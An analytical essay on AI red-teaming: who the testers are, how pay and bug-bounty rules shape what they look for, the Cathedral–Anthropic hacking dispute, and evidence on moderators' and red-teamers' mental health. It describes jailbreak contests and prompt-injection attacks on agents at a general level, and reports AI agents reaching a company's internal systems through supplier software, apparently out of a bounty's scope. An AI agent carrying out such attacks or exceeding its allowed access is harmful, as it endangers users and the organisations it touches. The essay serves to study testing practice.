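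In the opening overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI attributes part of its confidence in the model to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing." The overview also mentions difficult requests from human red-teamers, but gives no information about the number of testers or their backgrounds.

For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI used other AI models, including one called GPT-Red, instead of human testers to write the prompts. This makes the attackers' demographics irrelevant, but people still had to decide what would count as a successful attack. They also chose which risks to cover, in this case biology, violence and cybersecurity. A demographic breakdown of human red-teamers would not include the people who made those decisions.

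Developers sometimes measure testing effort in hours instead of people. SecurityWeek reports that outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of request. That total doesn't show whether ten people worked for 100 hours each or 500 people worked for two. Ten people might be better at finding a jailbreak that takes days to develop, while 500 would probably bring a wider range of ideas.

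### Volunteers, experts and bounty hunters

The DEF CON event in 2023 drew far more people than any of the groups in the table, but a large group can still have a narrow range of backgrounds. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observed three public events and interviewed 26 people. One interviewee who had taken part at DEF CON was a community college student from a small town in India. The student had asked a model about the town and received a vague answer that could have described almost anywhere. Someone who had never heard of the town could not have planned that test, but one participant's account doesn't show how many others brought this kind of knowledge.

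The people Singh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who should test AI systems. One, identified as Zhì, complained that companies such as OpenAI were outsourcing work to people without expertise in AI, and asked why anyone should trust their results. A doctor who also worked in machine learning argued for involving medical experts, because a model can do well on exam questions and still fail in ways only a practising doctor would notice. Others thought people needed experience of a culture to recognise what would offend its members. These positions are compatible if each type of tester works on a different kind of flaw, but they are hard to satisfy together when an organiser has room for only ten people.

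The interviews also suggest that organisers return to the same people. An academic called Emma had tested models for several companies and felt that each job improved the next. A researcher and artist called Caroline said that companies often turn to civil society groups, especially those working on online abuse of women. Experienced testers are valuable, but companies that hire the same expert share that expert's blind spots. Because companies rarely name their testers, outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

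Less is known about people who enter bounties for AI safety problems. Bug bounty platforms, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, publish surveys of their users' age, sex, country and similar characteristics. Users choose whether to respond, and the platforms have a commercial interest in how their users look because they sell access to them. Most of the work on these platforms concerns ordinary security flaws, so even a representative survey would not show who enters a bounty for, say, getting an AI system to give dangerous biological advice, especially if the developer invites only selected people.

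### Contract workers who read conversations

Another group sees AI systems misbehave without trying to provoke it. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors work out what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Their main job is to make the chatbot more helpful and less likely to flatter people, but they are also instructed to pass on tasks that raise safety concerns. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

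These contractors are closer to annotators than to red-teamers. Like content moderators, they can come across a harm that no tester imagined, though they may not recognise it. They also choose tasks from a dashboard, so if some of them avoid conversations in certain languages or on upsetting subjects, that could affect what they report. Cox does not provide evidence on whether it does.

The best available description of such workers in the United States covers a much broader group. The union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 people who do data work for AI systems and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The union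 represents workers in this industry and campaigns for better conditions, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Still, if the figure on training is even roughly right, a company that employs hundreds of reviewers may have far fewer who can recognise a subtle error in medical or legal advice.

### What published reports can't answer

A shortage of published information doesn't prove that testers are a narrow group. A company might have recruited people from thirty countries without publishing the details. It might also have records that link testers' backgrounds to their findings, which would let it do the analysis that Anthropic could not do in 2022. Outsiders can't distinguish such a company from one that has never asked its testers where they come from.

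The published breakdowns also leave out people who declined to take part or quit early, so they can't show the effect of self-selection. If every tester who found racist abuse distressing had left in the first week, a survey of those who finished would describe that group accurately but contain no information about the testers who left.

Some secrecy protects the testers. Red-teamers may write hundreds of hateful messages, and few would want anyone to trace these back to them. Publishing results by ethnicity could make that possible in a small group. In *STAR*, for instance, only one participant (0.3%) was Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. A company could avoid that risk and still publish the number of testers, the languages they worked in, and the share of attacks that came from the few most active testers.

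## What do pay, prizes and employers push testers to look for?

In Anthropic's 2022 study, about 50 people, or roughly 15% of the crowdworkers, wrote most of the attacks. The way Anthropic paid workers probably helps explain this. After each paid set of five conversations, they chose whether to do another. Someone who was quick or enjoyed the work could do hundreds of conversations, while others did a few sets and left.

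### Pay per conversation

The rate on Mechanical Turk works out at $1.50 to $1.90 a conversation, so a worker who takes three minutes over each one earns twice as much an hour as one who takes six. Thinking up an unusual attack takes time, which lowers the worker's hourly pay.

At these rates, it made sense for testers to reuse a template, such as the one for insults, where combining ten groups with 26 letters gives 260 attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* calls the results low-quality data and attributes the tactic to the incentives on Mechanical Turk, where people earn more by finishing more tasks in the time they have. All 260 attacks may reveal the same flaw, even though they look like a lot of testing.

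Repeated attempts can reveal rare failures. If a model gives in to a request like this once in 200 tries, a worker who makes 260 attempts has about a 73% chance of seeing it happen. Paying per conversation therefore works well for finding flaws that are quick to test for but rarely appear. It works much less well for finding a harm that emerges only after half an hour of conversation, because the worker could have finished a whole set in that time.

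Workers also had little financial reason to target the models' weakest areas, because a failed conversation counted towards a set just as a successful one did. Requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. Among the five most common topics, the success rate was relatively high for lying, cheating and other non-violent wrongdoing, perhaps because those attacks were subtler.

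When a small share of testers do most of the testing, the team is in effect smaller than it looks. Suppose 16 of the 324 workers, or 5%, could recognise a particular harm. If that ability were unrelated to how much they worked, only two or three of them would be among the 50 most active. The rest would contribute little, so whether the test found the harm could depend largely on what those two or three people chose to try.

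This would matter less if the most active workers were also the best. Anthropic estimated that some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies, but pay per conversation encourages fast workers to stay, whether or not they are skilled. An organiser could limit the number of sets per person, or pay extra for a new kind of flaw. Hourly pay, which Anthropic's Upwork workers received, removes the reward for rushing but doesn't reward anyone for finding flaws.

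### How bounties direct the search

A bounty pays only for results. Bounty hunters can work for a month and earn nothing, so they have good reason to study the rules before they start.

A bug bounty's scope rules list the problems the company will pay for. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for example, covers attacks on AI agents, which are systems that can browse the web or take other actions for a user. The attacker plants text that tricks the agent into doing something harmful or leaking the user's private information. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify.

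That threshold excludes flukes and helps engineers reproduce the problem. It also gives hunters a reason to drop an attack that works one time in ten, although a criminal who tried such an attack on 10,000 people would succeed about a thousand times. Some other eligible problems threaten OpenAI more than the public, such as leaks of its proprietary information or ways for users to evade a ban.

Companies usually pay for in-scope flaws by severity. OpenAI offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws when it launched its first bounty in 2023, and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. In November 2026 it increased most of its rewards again. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The basic reward for an exceptional finding is still capped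 at $100,000, but bonuses can raise the total to $172,000. The change therefore most benefits hunters who find serious but unexceptional flaws.

The gap between large and small rewards affects what each hunter can afford to look for. Suppose a hunter can spend a week on a search with a 60% chance of earning $200, or on one with a 2% chance of earning $20,000. The first pays $120 on average and the second $400, but the second pays nothing in 49 weeks out of 50. A hunter who needs to pay rent may sensibly choose the first.

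Bounties also normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so if four hunters find the same one, three earn nothing. This saves the company from paying four times for one fix, and it encourages hunters to report quickly and look where others haven't. But it also discourages them from sharing half-finished ideas and from reporting flaws they suspect someone else has already reported. The company therefore gets fewer duplicate reports, which it could have used to estimate how many flaws remain.

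In July 2025, OpenAI announced a private bounty on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent, offering $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all ten dangerous questions in a set. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 that year for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard against similar misuse. Prizes like these attract people willing to spend weeks on one difficult attack. They give testers little reason to report that a model is slightly too helpful on a single question, although OpenAI said it might make smaller awards for partial success.

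### Why hunters move on

The longer people search a product, the harder it gets to find something new. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. They found that a bug hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell quickly, and that companies could hardly raise rewards fast enough to compensate. Hunters did better by moving to a newly launched programme, where nobody had yet reported the easy flaws.

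A month with few reports in an old bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that the product is safe, because the hunters may have gone elsewhere. The same study suggests that a company does better by recruiting new people with different expertise than by paying existing hunters more for the next flaw, though a bigger crowd also means more competition for each reward.

Some of OpenAI's bonuses appear to address this problem. Its new loyalty scheme has five tiers with increasing bonuses, which gives hunters a reason to stay when flaws become scarce. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI will also set aside money for short campaigns on newly launched features, where easy flaws are most likely to remain. However, hunters who stay for years may keep the same blind spots even as they get to know the product well.

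Bug bounty hunters consider more than money. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) ran two surveys, of 56 and 159 hunters, and interviewed 24. Rewards and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, while reputation, surprisingly, was one of the least important. Hunters saw scope as the biggest difference between programmes. Their most serious complaints were about communication, including unresponsive companies and disputes over reports.

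A company that communicates poorly can lose findings as well as goodwill, because a hunter who has waited months for an answer may not bother to report the next flaw. Changing the reward rates can also cause resentment, and hunters who expect a rise have a reason to delay their reports. OpenAI applied its new rates to unpaid reports and topped up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days.

### Harms that bounties leave out

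To pay a tester for finding a flaw, a company has to be able to confirm the flaw, set a price for it and, ideally, fix it. That is easy with a leaked credit card number but hard when the legal chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in dialect. Each answer may look acceptable by itself, and the difference may appear only when someone compares hundreds of them. There may also be no single fault for an engineer to repair.

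OpenAI may pay for problems outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The dialect problem might meet the first condition but would be unlikely to meet the second. A hunter would have to do a small research project before finding out whether the problem qualified, so it makes more sense to look for flaws with a published reward.

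Twitter used software to decide which part of a large picture to show in a preview, and users had complained that the previews favoured white faces. At DEF CON in 2021, the company released the code and offered prizes to anyone who could show that it caused harm. Judges scored the entries on a published scale based on the type of harm and the number of people affected, so entrants didn't need to find a security hole.

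Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the first prize of $3,500. Kulynych generated artificial faces and altered them gradually to see which changes made the software rate a face as more worth showing. It tended to give higher ratings to faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other prizewinning entries found that the software was likely to crop out people with white hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favoured English writing over Arabic. Twitter's published research had concentrated on race and gender, so the contest extended the search to groups the company had not tested.

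The contest is encouraging, but it was an easy case. The software did one narrow job, entrants could run it as often as they liked, and Twitter had already started to phase it out, so bad publicity would have done little damage. A company that ran the same contest on a general-purpose chatbot would have to judge claims about any subject or group of people. It would also be paying outsiders to expose flaws in a product it still wanted to sell.

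### Unpaid enthusiasts

Many people probe chatbots for no money, and they can ignore a bounty's scope. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed dozens of people who attack language models. Curiosity and fun were strong motives, and some were also concerned about the harm the models might do. The interviewees generally meant no harm themselves, wanted to find a model's limits, and relied heavily on sharing tricks with one another.

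Testers who would lose a bounty by reporting second keep their discoveries secret, while enthusiasts post theirs and others develop them further. Posting also gives working attacks to people with worse intentions, and sometimes the developer learns of them at the same time as everyone else.

However, curiosity also biases testers towards the strange and the difficult, and a screenshot of a chatbot behaving outrageously is fun to share. Checking whether a model gives worse answers in dialect may mean asking the same 300 questions in both dialect and the standard language, then scoring every reply. Few people would do that in their free time unless the problem affected them or someone they knew.

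Paid testers can also care about the cause. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers, who earned $1.50 a conversation, generally enjoyed the task and felt motivated by a mission to make AI less harmful. They may have answered more favourably because Anthropic was paying them, but their answers are still a reason not to assume that they all worked only for the money.

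### Legal risk and safe harbour

People who test an AI system without an invitation risk losing access to it, because developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards and a developer can close the account of anyone who tries. In the United States, testers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to computers without authorisation. Even an unlikely lawsuit can put people off, and so can the threat of losing an account. For example, a freelance translator who depends on a chatbot for work might decline to test it for fear of being locked out.

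Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers are discouraged from doing work in the public interest by the risk of being sued or losing their accounts. They propose that developers make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow accepted practice for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. This is also needed because a promise not to sue is of little use to researchers who are locked out of the system.

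One objection is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers could let independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or give people whose accounts they suspend a fair way to appeal. The first option is easier to run, but it again limits who gets to test, because people with no university connection may struggle to find anyone to vouch for them. Developers' own access programmes for researchers raise a similar concern, because the developer decides whom to admit and may prefer people who are unlikely to criticise it.

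Invited testers often have to accept confidentiality terms. OpenAI required participants in its 2025 biological bounty to sign an agreement that covered their prompts, the model's replies and their findings. It makes sense to keep secret a method that gets a model to give dangerous biological advice. But an agreement that covers all findings also stops testers from warning the public if they think the company has been too slow to fix something. It may also deter people who want to be able to publish.

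### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a disagreement over a bounty's rules became public. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, relays a Washington Post account of Cathedral's draft report. According to that account, the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and staff messages through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies.

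Anthropic confirmed the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also accused Cathedral of breaking its bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything Cathedral had done. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's cybersecurity work, called the approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on flaws in several outside products, as Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*.

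Cathedral defended itself by saying it had followed good practice in security research and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to the same report, Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that it cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request and thought that the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

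The two sides also disagreed about how long the break-in took. Graham put it at several days rather than 12 hours, but they may have been timing different things. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. The 12 hours seem to cover only the later search through other companies' products. If so, Cathedral did roughly what Maillart and colleagues' research would predict and left a well-defended target for an easier one, which in this case was outside the rules.

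A company has sound reasons to exclude its suppliers' software from a bug bounty. It can't give permission to attack a product it doesn't own, and an attack could harm the supplier's other customers. But a real intruder would ignore the exclusion, and hunters who obey it will leave that route untested. Anthropic could have hired a firm to examine the route with the suppliers' consent, though this is slower and more expensive than a bounty.

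Cathedral was an unusual bounty hunter. Investors had valued it at $1.4 billion, so it had far more to gain from attention than from any reward. A week after the story broke, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would use OpenAI's models to help test its defences. A hunter working alone, without lawyers or investors, would have had much more to lose if accused of breaking the rules. Unclear rules may therefore leave risky tests mostly to well-funded testers.

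### AI-written bug reports

Until recently, the effort of writing a plausible report discouraged people from sending in bad ones. A chatbot can now write a plausible, technically detailed report in seconds, and somebody at the company still has to check it.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that a huge range of devices use. In *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about 20% of the security reports curl's volunteer maintainers received in the first half of 2025 were AI slop, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe a genuine vulnerability. In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the project would stop paying cash rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to send in badly researched ones.

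Ending the rewards also removes the incentive for people who do good work. Companies with more money can try to reward quality instead. OpenAI now multiplies the basic reward for high-quality reports. As Pogorelec notes, the company says that a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps engineers isolate the problem and develop a fix. A demonstration is also harder to fake than a description. But requiring one favours flaws that testers can demonstrate on demand, which again means security holes more than unfair or misleading answers.

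AI also finds many real flaws. In autumn 2025, curl's developers fixed dozens of bugs after a researcher sent them results from AI-based tools, and Stenberg praised the work. Wright reports that a year later, researchers used an OpenAI model to discover major vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Governments and other organisations took their sites offline while they installed a fix. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. Under the plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

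These tools will probably make bounty hunting more competitive. If many hunters run similar software on the same product, they will tend to find the same flaws, and most will go unpaid because only the first to report a flaw is paid. OpenAI's own engineers also use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, so they will fix some flaws before any outsider looks. Hunters would then earn most by trying what the software doesn't, as Cathedral did when it turned from Anthropic's code to Anthropic's suppliers. This would send hunters towards social harms only if a company pays for reports of them.

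### Red-teamers and their managers in China

Employees get paid whether or not they find anything, which frees them from some of these pressures. But their managers decide what they test, how long they have and what happens to the results. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work in technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

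The researchers found the first interviewees through networking and social media sites and asked them to suggest others, a method known as snowball sampling. People tend to suggest friends and colleagues, so several interviewees may have described the same workplaces or shared the same grievances. Only two were women, and some of the most striking accounts come from one person. The interviews are useful evidence of how an employer can narrow a test, but they can't show how common such practices are in China, let alone elsewhere.

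Late testing can discourage serious findings. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming came after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive and delays the launch. A red-teamer at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win because it would save a lot of trouble later.

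Another outsourced red-teamer had worked on weather-prediction software. The team got it to produce entertaining reports of invented weather disasters, which the managers at first thought they might use for promotion on social media. The team also found a way into the underlying system that let them pause the weather sensors. The managers were furious and ordered them to stop the attacks. The red-teamers then switched off the monitoring features that their attacks relied on, although the defenders had no way to repair the weakness. The testers had tried the right thing, succeeded and recognised the danger, and the process failed only when they reported it.

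Red teams were also often too junior to insist on their findings. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A student who hopes for a permanent job can't easily tell senior engineers that their design is unsafe, and may learn to report only problems that are easy to fix. Ren and colleagues found that university researchers, who had no product to launch, were more willing to take their findings to regulators.

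Some employers chose in advance what testers would look for. One red-teamer was among four people checking an AI system that wrote comments on a social media platform. Each monitored a different set of keywords, and the team discussed nothing beyond those lists. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them.

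A keyword list makes testing consistent and gives a regulator something to check, but it will miss any harm that a system can express in ordinary words, including most bad advice. A company that mainly wants to satisfy the regulator may not mind. An engineer at an online shopping company told the researchers that the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant in the industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out and stricter safety would make the product worse for customers.

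One interviewee thought that red-teamers who worked closely with developers and knew how they had trained a model looked for faults in that training and became less creative. A manager on another project told testers to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. That may produce new ideas, but then nobody checks whether the old attacks still work.

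Few of the teams drew on research about the people who would use the product. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the red-teamers were trying to protect, the answers were vague and varied. They included teenagers, people who believe things too easily, and "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform. One exception was a product manager for a school education system, who wanted to test for misleading answers that were "not good" for children even if no one would call them harmful. Another was a team that had surveyed users and concluded that older people who received one false weather alert might never trust the service again.

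Managers also influenced who tested what. A woman who worked as a red-teamer at the shopping company described how managers gradually gave women all the testing for AI-generated pornography. Most of the team had been men when she joined. A male colleague who had already resigned told her the images had affected his sex life, and a manager said the work could damage men's health. Men who complained moved to other tasks or left, and managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit.

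She added that the room felt more normal when a woman presented such images than when a man did, which made it easier to keep giving women the work. By her account, the managers chose the people they thought would put up with it, though women may well recognise some harms in pornographic output that men would overlook.

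## How does the work affect testers' mental health?

Researchers know more about the mental health of content moderators than of red-teamers, because large platforms employed moderators years before there were chatbots to test. Most of the evidence on moderators comes from questionnaires they filled in while still in the job.

### Surveys of content moderators

For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Most respondents were women, most worked in Europe, and on average they had been moderators for more than four years. Of the 213 who started the survey, 188 completed the Core-10, a set of ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and everyday functioning over the past week.

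About a third of them (34.6%) scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Just over half (53%) scored above the cut-off that separates clinical from non-clinical groups, and only 6.9% were in the healthy range.

Pendse and colleagues cite this survey in their paper on red-teamers but say 93.1% of respondents had moderate to severe distress. The correct figure is 34.6%, or about 65 people. The higher figure appears to be the share of everyone outside the healthy range (100 − 6.9), which includes about 40% of respondents whose scores were worse than healthy but below the clinical cut-off.

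Moderators who saw something distressing every day scored worse than those who saw it less than once a month. The link was no longer statistically significant once Spence and colleagues accounted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The researchers concluded that a good working environment protects moderators. But poor mental health may also cause some of these differences, since a depressed person may withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about resting. The researchers themselves say that trouble switching off from work could be a symptom of distress.

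Ruth Spence and Jeffrey DeMarco later surveyed 160 moderators at one international company. Just over a quarter had moderate to severe distress, according to Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025). The lower figure might reflect better conditions at that company, which had a dedicated wellbeing service, or staff might have been reluctant to admit problems in a survey of only their employer's workers. With samples of this size, the difference could also be due to chance.

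### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

A high distress score isn't a diagnosis. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires for particular conditions, including depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which memories of a traumatic event keep intruding and the person avoids reminders of it. They also had trained interviewers assess a smaller group.

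They recruited their larger sample of 166 moderators through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had handled images or accounts of child abuse. They reported an average of 13 unwanted work-related memories in the previous two weeks. On the questionnaires, 25.9% scored high enough for probable PTSD and 48.5% for probable depression.

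The paper also gives a PTSD rate of 47.8%, and at one point describes this as about half the sample. Both PTSD figures are based on the same 43 people, who make up 25.9% of all 166 moderators and 47.8% of the 90 who reported an event that counts as a trauma under the diagnostic rules. The correct figure for the whole group is 25.9%.

The smaller sample had 19 moderators in the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 people who did technical support or labelled data they did not expect to be upsetting. The two groups were similar in age, income and education.

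| | 19 moderators | 26 comparison workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 person | nobody |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 people | nobody |
| Major depression at some point in life, by interview | 11 people | 7 people |

Five moderators passed the questionnaire cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. Questionnaires are useful for finding people who may need help, but they also flag many who don't have the disorder. Some of the paper's comparisons therefore seem overstated. Gauthier and colleagues compare the questionnaire rates for depression with rates of 2% to 10% in the general population. But 31% of the comparison workers also passed the depression cut-off, and their difference from the moderators was not statistically significant.

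Two other striking results need care. Moderators were "eight times" as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this rests on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group. Interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe, with a very large effect size of 1.5. However, they rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which included all 19 moderators, because their work counted as one, but only one of the 26 comparison workers. The other 25 apparently entered the calculation as zeros. The moderators' average was about 5 on a scale that runs to 80.

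Eleven of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression at some time, which is perhaps the clearest warning sign. But Gauthier and colleagues didn't assess anyone before they took the job, so some of these episodes may have begun before it. Three months later, the moderators and the comparison workers no longer differed significantly in depression or mood disorders. The comparison workers were more likely than the moderators to drink at hazardous levels.

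Hours of exposure did not predict symptoms in either sample. This is weak evidence that exposure is harmless, because most of these moderators spent four hours a day or less on distressing material, and too few spent eight hours for an effect to be detected. The best predictor of symptoms was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". Such thoughts are themselves a feature of depression, so this result may not do much to explain why moderators become ill.

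### Lawsuits and diagnoses

Selena Scola, a former Facebook moderator in California, sued the company in 2018, saying that the work had given her PTSD. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case on behalf of more than 10,000 current and former moderators in the United States. Each could receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Gillespie and colleagues note that lawsuits like this have drawn on the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which counts repeated exposure to traumatic material as a possible cause of PTSD if it happens at work, but not if people see the same images on a screen in their free time.

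Moderators who had reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi, Kenya, sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, and the outsourcing firm Samasource. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that 144 of the 185 people in the case had volunteered for a psychological assessment. Ian Kanyanya, who led mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed PTSD in all 144. Symptoms were severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases, and most of these people had left the job at least a year earlier.

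The rate of illness among all moderators could be much lower than the 100% found among claimants. People join a lawsuit over psychological injury because they believe they have been injured, and those who feel worst have the most reason to volunteer for an assessment. Suppose a company had employed 1,000 moderators and 144 of them, all with PTSD, came forward. Their assessments would be the same whether nobody else was ill, making the true rate 14%, or half of the remaining 856 were also ill, making it 57%.

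The Kenyan diagnoses are still important evidence because they suggest that the harm can be severe and can last long after someone leaves, which a survey of current staff would miss. But they don't show how much of the harm came from the images rather than from low pay, losing the job or earlier trauma. A court has to consider such questions for the people in the case rather than for moderators in general.

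Surveys of volunteers can make the rate of illness look too high or too low. Distressed moderators may be keen to describe what the work has done to them, or may avoid any reminder of it. These surveys also usually miss people who have already left. If 30 of 100 recruits become ill and 20 of those 30 resign, only 10 of the 80 people left to survey will be ill, or 12.5%. To measure the risk properly, researchers would have to assess new recruits before they start and follow all of them, including those who leave.

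### What red-teamers share with moderators

Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on red-teamers' mental health. They argued for learning from the experience of content moderators, whose work involves similar material, instead of waiting for lawsuits like the moderators'.

Red-teamers probably face some of the same risk as content moderators. A violent image generated by an AI system can be as vivid as a photograph. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had tested AI systems, wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that the work took a deep emotional toll and that they expected to remember one generated picture of a severed head for far too long. But unlike a moderator watching a real killing, a red-teamer can know that nobody died to make the picture. Whether this knowledge protects people is an open question.

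The amount of exposure can also differ greatly. In the mid-2023 *AURA* survey by Zhang and colleagues, 61% of all respondents handled content for 30 to 40 hours a week. The nine red-teamers among them handled it for a median of 15 hours a week, and a median of an hour and a half at a stretch. A moderator's injury rate therefore can't be applied directly to someone who tests a chatbot two afternoons a week, though it may be a better guide for the growing number of people who test full time.

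Red-teamers also face a pressure that moderators don't, because doing their job well means getting worse material out of the system. The most successful testers may therefore see the most disturbing replies. A good moderator removes more bad posts, but this doesn't cause worse ones to appear in the queue.

### The argument about moral injury

Pendse and colleagues see moral injury as the particular danger of acting out a harmful role. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs.

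Someone with PTSD may fear that the danger will return, while someone with a moral injury may feel safe but believe they have become a worse person. A person can have both. Moderators can suffer moral injury too, for example by watching abuse they can't stop. The claim about red-teamers is that taking an active part makes moral injury more likely.

Pendse and colleagues support this with evidence from other occupations. Several studies found that American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after accounting for how much violence each had been exposed to. This is the best evidence that causing harm can do psychological damage beyond that of witnessing it. But killing in war is also the least similar to red-teaming, because a soldier who has killed someone knows that the death can't be undone. A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to write a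 threat has harmed nobody, and may have prevented someone from receiving a real one.

Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety, and some have symptoms of PTSD and intrusive thoughts. Like red-teamers, they repeatedly do something distressing because an employer and society want it done. But in slaughterhouses the animals really die. The work is also often dangerous and badly paid, which could make people depressed without any moral conflict. It would be fairer to compare workers who kill animals with others in the same plant who don't.

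Slater and colleagues studied stress without a real victim by recreating the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in virtual reality. In Milgram's experiment, an authority figure tells people to give electric shocks to a learner who makes mistakes. Here the learner was a computer-generated woman. Participants knew that she wasn't real, but they still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress when they shocked her.

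This result makes it hard to argue that red-teamers must be unaffected because they know they are talking to software. But it only partly supports Pendse and colleagues' argument, because stress during an experiment is not the same as lasting shame. People's hearts also race during horror films. The reaction was weaker when participants communicated with the learner only by text, which is how most people test chatbots. Red-teamers also have a good reason to pretend, whereas the participants were hurting the learner for wrong answers on a word test.

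Actors may offer a closer parallel. Pendse and colleagues cite cases of actors who began to mistake a character's thoughts for their own or had nightmares about the character's traumas. Some who played patients with depression or cancer, to help train medical students, developed similar symptoms in daily life. The harm comes from a role the actor can't leave behind, not from guilt about having done wrong, since the performance hurts no one else, has a worthwhile purpose, and everyone knows it is a performance. Gillespie and colleagues describe a similar risk of a "loss of self" among undercover police officers.

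These parallels make it plausible that playing a harmful role can upset people even when there is no victim. Only studies of red-teamers themselves can show how often they suffer lasting moral injury, or whether their risk is higher than a moderator's.

### Interviews with red-teamers

Among studies of this kind, Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on *AURA*, for which Zhang and colleagues interviewed 22 content workers. Seven of them did red-teaming, and most of those seven also moderated or labelled content. One described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers used language, then sharing this with the team. The researchers concluded that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output.

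Another red-teamer's account suggests why this might happen. This person liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because it reassured them that "I didn't come up with this". The replies could be just as offensive whoever had written the prompts, so exposure alone doesn't explain the relief, which seems to have come from not feeling responsible for the idea. One remark can't establish a rule, but it fits the theory of moral injury better than any of the parallels with other jobs.

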